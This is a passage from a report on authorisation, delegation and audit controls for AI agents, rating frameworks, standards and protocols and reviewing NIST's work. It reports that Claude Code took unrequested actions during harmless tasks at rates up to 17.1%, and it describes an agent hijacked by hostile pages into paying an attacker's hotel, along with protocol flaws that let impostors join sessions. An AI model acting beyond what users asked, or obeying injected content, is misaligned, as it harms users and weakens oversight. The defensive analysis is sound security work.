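This arrangement also makes deletion easier. If the log contains only the hash of the passport number and the random value, the company can delete both from the separate store without changing the chain. Cowper (2026) describes another method, which replaces an entry containing personal data with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's identifier, time and links to other entries. The chain remains connected, but nobody can recompute the original entry's hash from the tombstone.

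Dalugoda's tokens are signed but not encrypted, so every agent that handles one can read Ana's identifier. An agent can remove the identifier before passing the token on, but this invalidates the first signature. Dalugoda recommends using meaningless identifiers that only the issuer can link to a name.

### A grant is not proof of understanding

Even a complete record supports only limited conclusions about Ana:

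| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The agent's log shows a click on "confirm" | The agent's software recorded a confirmation under Ana's account |
| The issuer's log has a grant for this payee and amount | Someone logged in as Ana approved these details |
| A passkey signature covers the payment | Someone able to use Ana's passkey approved the signed details |
| The booking firm issued a receipt | The firm states that it handled a request made with this token |

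Zhao stresses that neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood. Ana may have approved the payment without reading it, particularly after many earlier prompts. If she approved a batch, an auditor can check that the payment was in the batch, but not that she thought about it.

Saving the exact text and warnings on her screen would give the company better evidence of what she knew. If the screen showed "Pay for hotel" but not the account number, the record would support her claim that she never agreed to that account. The record still would not show what she was thinking, and Zhao treats legal responsibility as a separate question.

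The record of the $480 booking at the attacker's hotel could be flawless, showing a genuine approval, the correct agents, a valid grant and a receipt from the firm. To find out why the agent chose that hotel, an investigator would also need the pages it read. Booth and colleagues list tracking an agent's prompts and data sources as a possible subject of their project.

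## Do current frameworks and standards supply these controls?

Toolkits for building agents mostly leave these controls to the developer, and each standard supplies only some of them. In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi derived eight requirements from their threat model of a hijacked agent. They used them to rate three widely used toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules:

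| Requirement | What it demands | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Cryptography links every agent's authority to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Attenuation | Each handover can only narrow authority | No | No |
| Binding | A stolen token is useless to any other program | No | Partly |
| Short lifetime | Credentials last only briefly | No | Yes |
| Rotation | Systems replace keys and secrets automatically | No | Partly |
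| Revocation | A withdrawal reaches the verifiers promptly | No | Partly |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain | No | No |
| Outside enforcement | Infrastructure makes the access decision, never the model | No | Partly |

Only the LangGraph rating comes from running the software. Dantuluri and Sundi built a working LangGraph application with a script in place of the model, so the test showed whether LangGraph would stop a forbidden call, not whether a model would make one. They rated CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting the code that runs tools, and MCP by reading the July 2026 specification.

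Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three toolkits is presented as an authorisation system. Their ratings cover default settings in particular versions, so a "no" means that the developer has to add the control. They did not examine how many developers do. They also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, none of these checked the actual values in each call before running it.

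Some suppliers now sell or publish the missing layer separately. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, September 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

MCP does better because its rules build on OAuth. It gets partial credit for binding because it limits each token to one server, not to one sender. The full mark for short lifetimes is generous, since OAuth lets an issuer choose a long lifetime. The marks for rotation, revocation and audit are unreliable because Dantuluri and Sundi change them without explanation when they rate MCP again alongside other standards. There, they give it no credit for rotation or revocation but partial credit for audit.

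### Nine standards, none of them complete

That second comparison covers nine standards and token formats. The ratings show which requirements each could satisfy:

| Requirement | Directly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Attenuation | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| Binding | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
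| Short lifetime | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Rotation | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation | None | Several, including OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE and Biscuit |
| Audit | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Outside enforcement | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

No standard appears in every row. Biscuit comes closest, absent only from the rotation row, but it fully meets just three of the eight requirements. The standards have different purposes. DPoP protects against theft, for example, while macaroons narrow authority.

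Work on combining existing standards is also unfinished. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile (an agreed set of rules for using existing standards together) that covers a handover between agents. Their own broker issues a narrower, short-lived token for each receiving agent and checks it outside the model, and such a profile would standardise this process.

Even all nine together would help only partly with revocation and audit. The table understates what is available for revocation because it omits the Shared Signals Framework, which organisations can use to tell each other about revoked sessions.

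Dantuluri and Sundi based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and they invite others to dispute the results. Token exchange, for example, gets full credit for traceable delegation, although its rules require a verifier to treat earlier agents in the chain as information only. Three standards get full credit for outside enforcement, but Dantuluri and Sundi also write that none of the nine standards requires it.

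The choice of requirements also affects the result. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of control, and they built their own broker to meet the list. A system could meet all eight requirements and still let an agent use one approval twice, because none of them requires the system to count how often an agent has used an approval.

### Specifications and running software

A rating based on a specification assumes that developers implement it correctly. In November 2025, Louck and colleagues had already found cases where this assumption fails, when they compared three protocols that agents use to communicate. They checked each for 14 kinds of weakness, but by different methods. They attacked the official server for CORAL, which includes blockchain payments, and a simulation they had built of the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). For Google's A2A, they relied on earlier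 literature.

CORAL's server failed to enforce its own access rules. In all 50 trials, it accepted a client that had a valid session number but the wrong key, and it also accepted a client with an invented agent name. The server logged the false name but kept the connection open, so an outsider could listen to the session.

The same server rejected every altered or replayed message, because it accepts messages only over a connection that is already open. Louck and colleagues did not establish whether an attacker could open a connection the server should have refused and then send false messages over it.

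ACP was vulnerable because it allows signed messages but does not require them. The simulation checked only some signatures, so altered and replayed messages got through, and the attackers extracted fictitious passport numbers. The researchers chose this configuration because they considered it common, so the test shows what can happen when a developer leaves the protection off, but it does not measure how often developers do so.

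Louck and colleagues ranked A2A as the most exposed of the three. That ranking is weak evidence because they did not test A2A, and its developers were already merging it with ACP.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, covered 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. It also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one authentication flaw. MCP's partial marks therefore describe what a careful implementation could achieve, and many deployed servers fall well short of that.

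### Two reviews of the research

Zhou and Zhang, whose review appeared in November 2026, sort research on agents' access control into four families:

- *policy*, which turns a task or a company's rules into limits
- *identity and delegation*, which establishes who is acting and with whose authority
- *enforcement*, which checks each action or access to a resource
- *information flow*, which controls where data may go after an agent has read it

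Most of the eight requirements concern identity and delegation, and outside enforcement belongs to the third family. None covers information flow, so a system could meet all eight and still let the travel agent put a colleague's passport number in a permitted message.

The review agrees that current standards are too coarse. Zhou and Zhang write that MCP and A2A standardise authentication and broad scopes, whereas research systems can tie authority to a single operation. But they doubt that joining correct components is enough, because a limit can disappear when one component translates it for the next. They express the condition for a safe translation as

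α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of tokens and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is every effect those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition fails if, for example, Ana approved up to 500 dollars for the booking firm but the token permits any payment.

To check this condition, software needs a description of what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make. If a contract leaves out an effect, the check can miss an unauthorised action. The contract also needs updating whenever the tool changes. An automatic check also requires that the policy and contracts are written in a sufficiently simple formal language, and that tools cannot act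 outside the controls.

Rashidi's July 2026 review of 39 papers on securing the machines where coding agents run put only two of them under identity and credential delegation. One extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials for agents. The other shows formally that a single agent whose identity nobody can verify undermines verification of every agent after it in the chain.

Rashidi's count of two delegation papers out of 39 may understate the research on delegation, because Rashidi assigned each paper to one category and covered only the boundary between an agent and its machine. Zhou and Zhang discuss ten proposals under a similar heading, including several described in earlier sections.

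Rashidi adds evidence that written rules often fail in use. ShellSieve, one of the reviewed projects, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Another project measured how often coding agents took unrequested actions during harmless tasks. Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating what it was authorised to do. The agent had permission for each of these actions, so narrower tokens would help only if they excluded them.

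Both reviews support Dantuluri and Sundi's finding that existing mechanisms solve separate parts of the problem, but the three papers disagree about what is missing. Dantuluri and Sundi want a profile that joins the standards, while Zhou and Zhang want limits to keep the same meaning as they pass between components. Rashidi is more concerned with testing, because researchers usually try their defences against attacks they designed themselves. The same criticism can be made of the 11 attacks on the broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built.

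### NIST's project

NIST is planning a project on agents' identity and authority, but it has not yet published a practice guide. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues appeared on 5 February 2026, with comments due by 2 April. It proposed that NIST build example systems from commercial products in its laboratory, then publish a guide to building them. Possible uses included office work, security analysis and software development.

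The paper's list of standards overlaps only partly with the nine above. It includes MCP, OAuth and its extensions, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but not macaroons or Biscuit, the only two rated as directly providing attenuation. It also includes Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as one graph. Booth and colleagues say it supports delegation and least privilege, so it might fill the gap inside a single company.

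The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November. The announcement still described the demonstration project as planned. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper used "AI".) The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, had released a summary of the responses and opened an online collection of resources, and was taking further comments with no deadline.

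In the meantime, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August based on the responses and on meetings with companies, warned against shared logins, long-lived keys, broad access and too many approval prompts. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Operators therefore have official advice on tokens, but not yet a tested example of the whole arrangement for agents.

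### Combine existing standards or write new ones?

Dantuluri and Sundi argue that the necessary parts already exist but that nobody had combined them for delegation between agents. NIST takes a similar view in its August post. Companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a single server and use DPoP to protect against token theft, so much of the present risk comes from not using these controls. The OpenID Foundation group (2026) also observed that the identity systems agents depend on are still maturing in use and deployment.

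NIST does expect the standards to change, and names several extensions that address gaps in the ratings:

- *Rich Authorization Requests* let a client ask for detailed permissions instead of a broad scope.
- *Transaction Tokens* would carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of calls and help to narrow it at each handover.
- *AuthZEN* gives applications a standard way to ask an outside service for an access decision.
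- *WIMSE* builds on existing protocols for identifying programs across several systems.

Aegis Labs (2026) disagreed with this starting point in its response to the concept paper, arguing that existing identity systems, designed for people and service accounts, do not extend cleanly to agents. It wants a third category of actor with its own authorisation model, and promotes a set of specifications for it. A commenter from the company Hushmesh, writing below NIST's post, raised the more specific problem that when agents from several organisations work together, each recipient also depends on the operators, key management and policy systems behind every agent. Hushmesh proposes new cryptographic identifiers that would make those dependencies verifiable.

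Dantuluri and Sundi's broker partly supports the case for combining standards. It imitates SPIFFE identities and macaroons within one short program, so it shows that the functions can work together, but not that products from different companies would. Either way, services still need to agree on a shared vocabulary for scopes and a common way to count uses of an approval. Both could be extensions to OAuth, and neither obviously requires a new kind of identity.

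The case for a new foundation is stronger for agents that a company does not control. NIST concedes that a business may be unable to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if they share a login. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is in the early stages of work on credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST's first project will not solve this problem, because it excludes external agents from untrusted sources.
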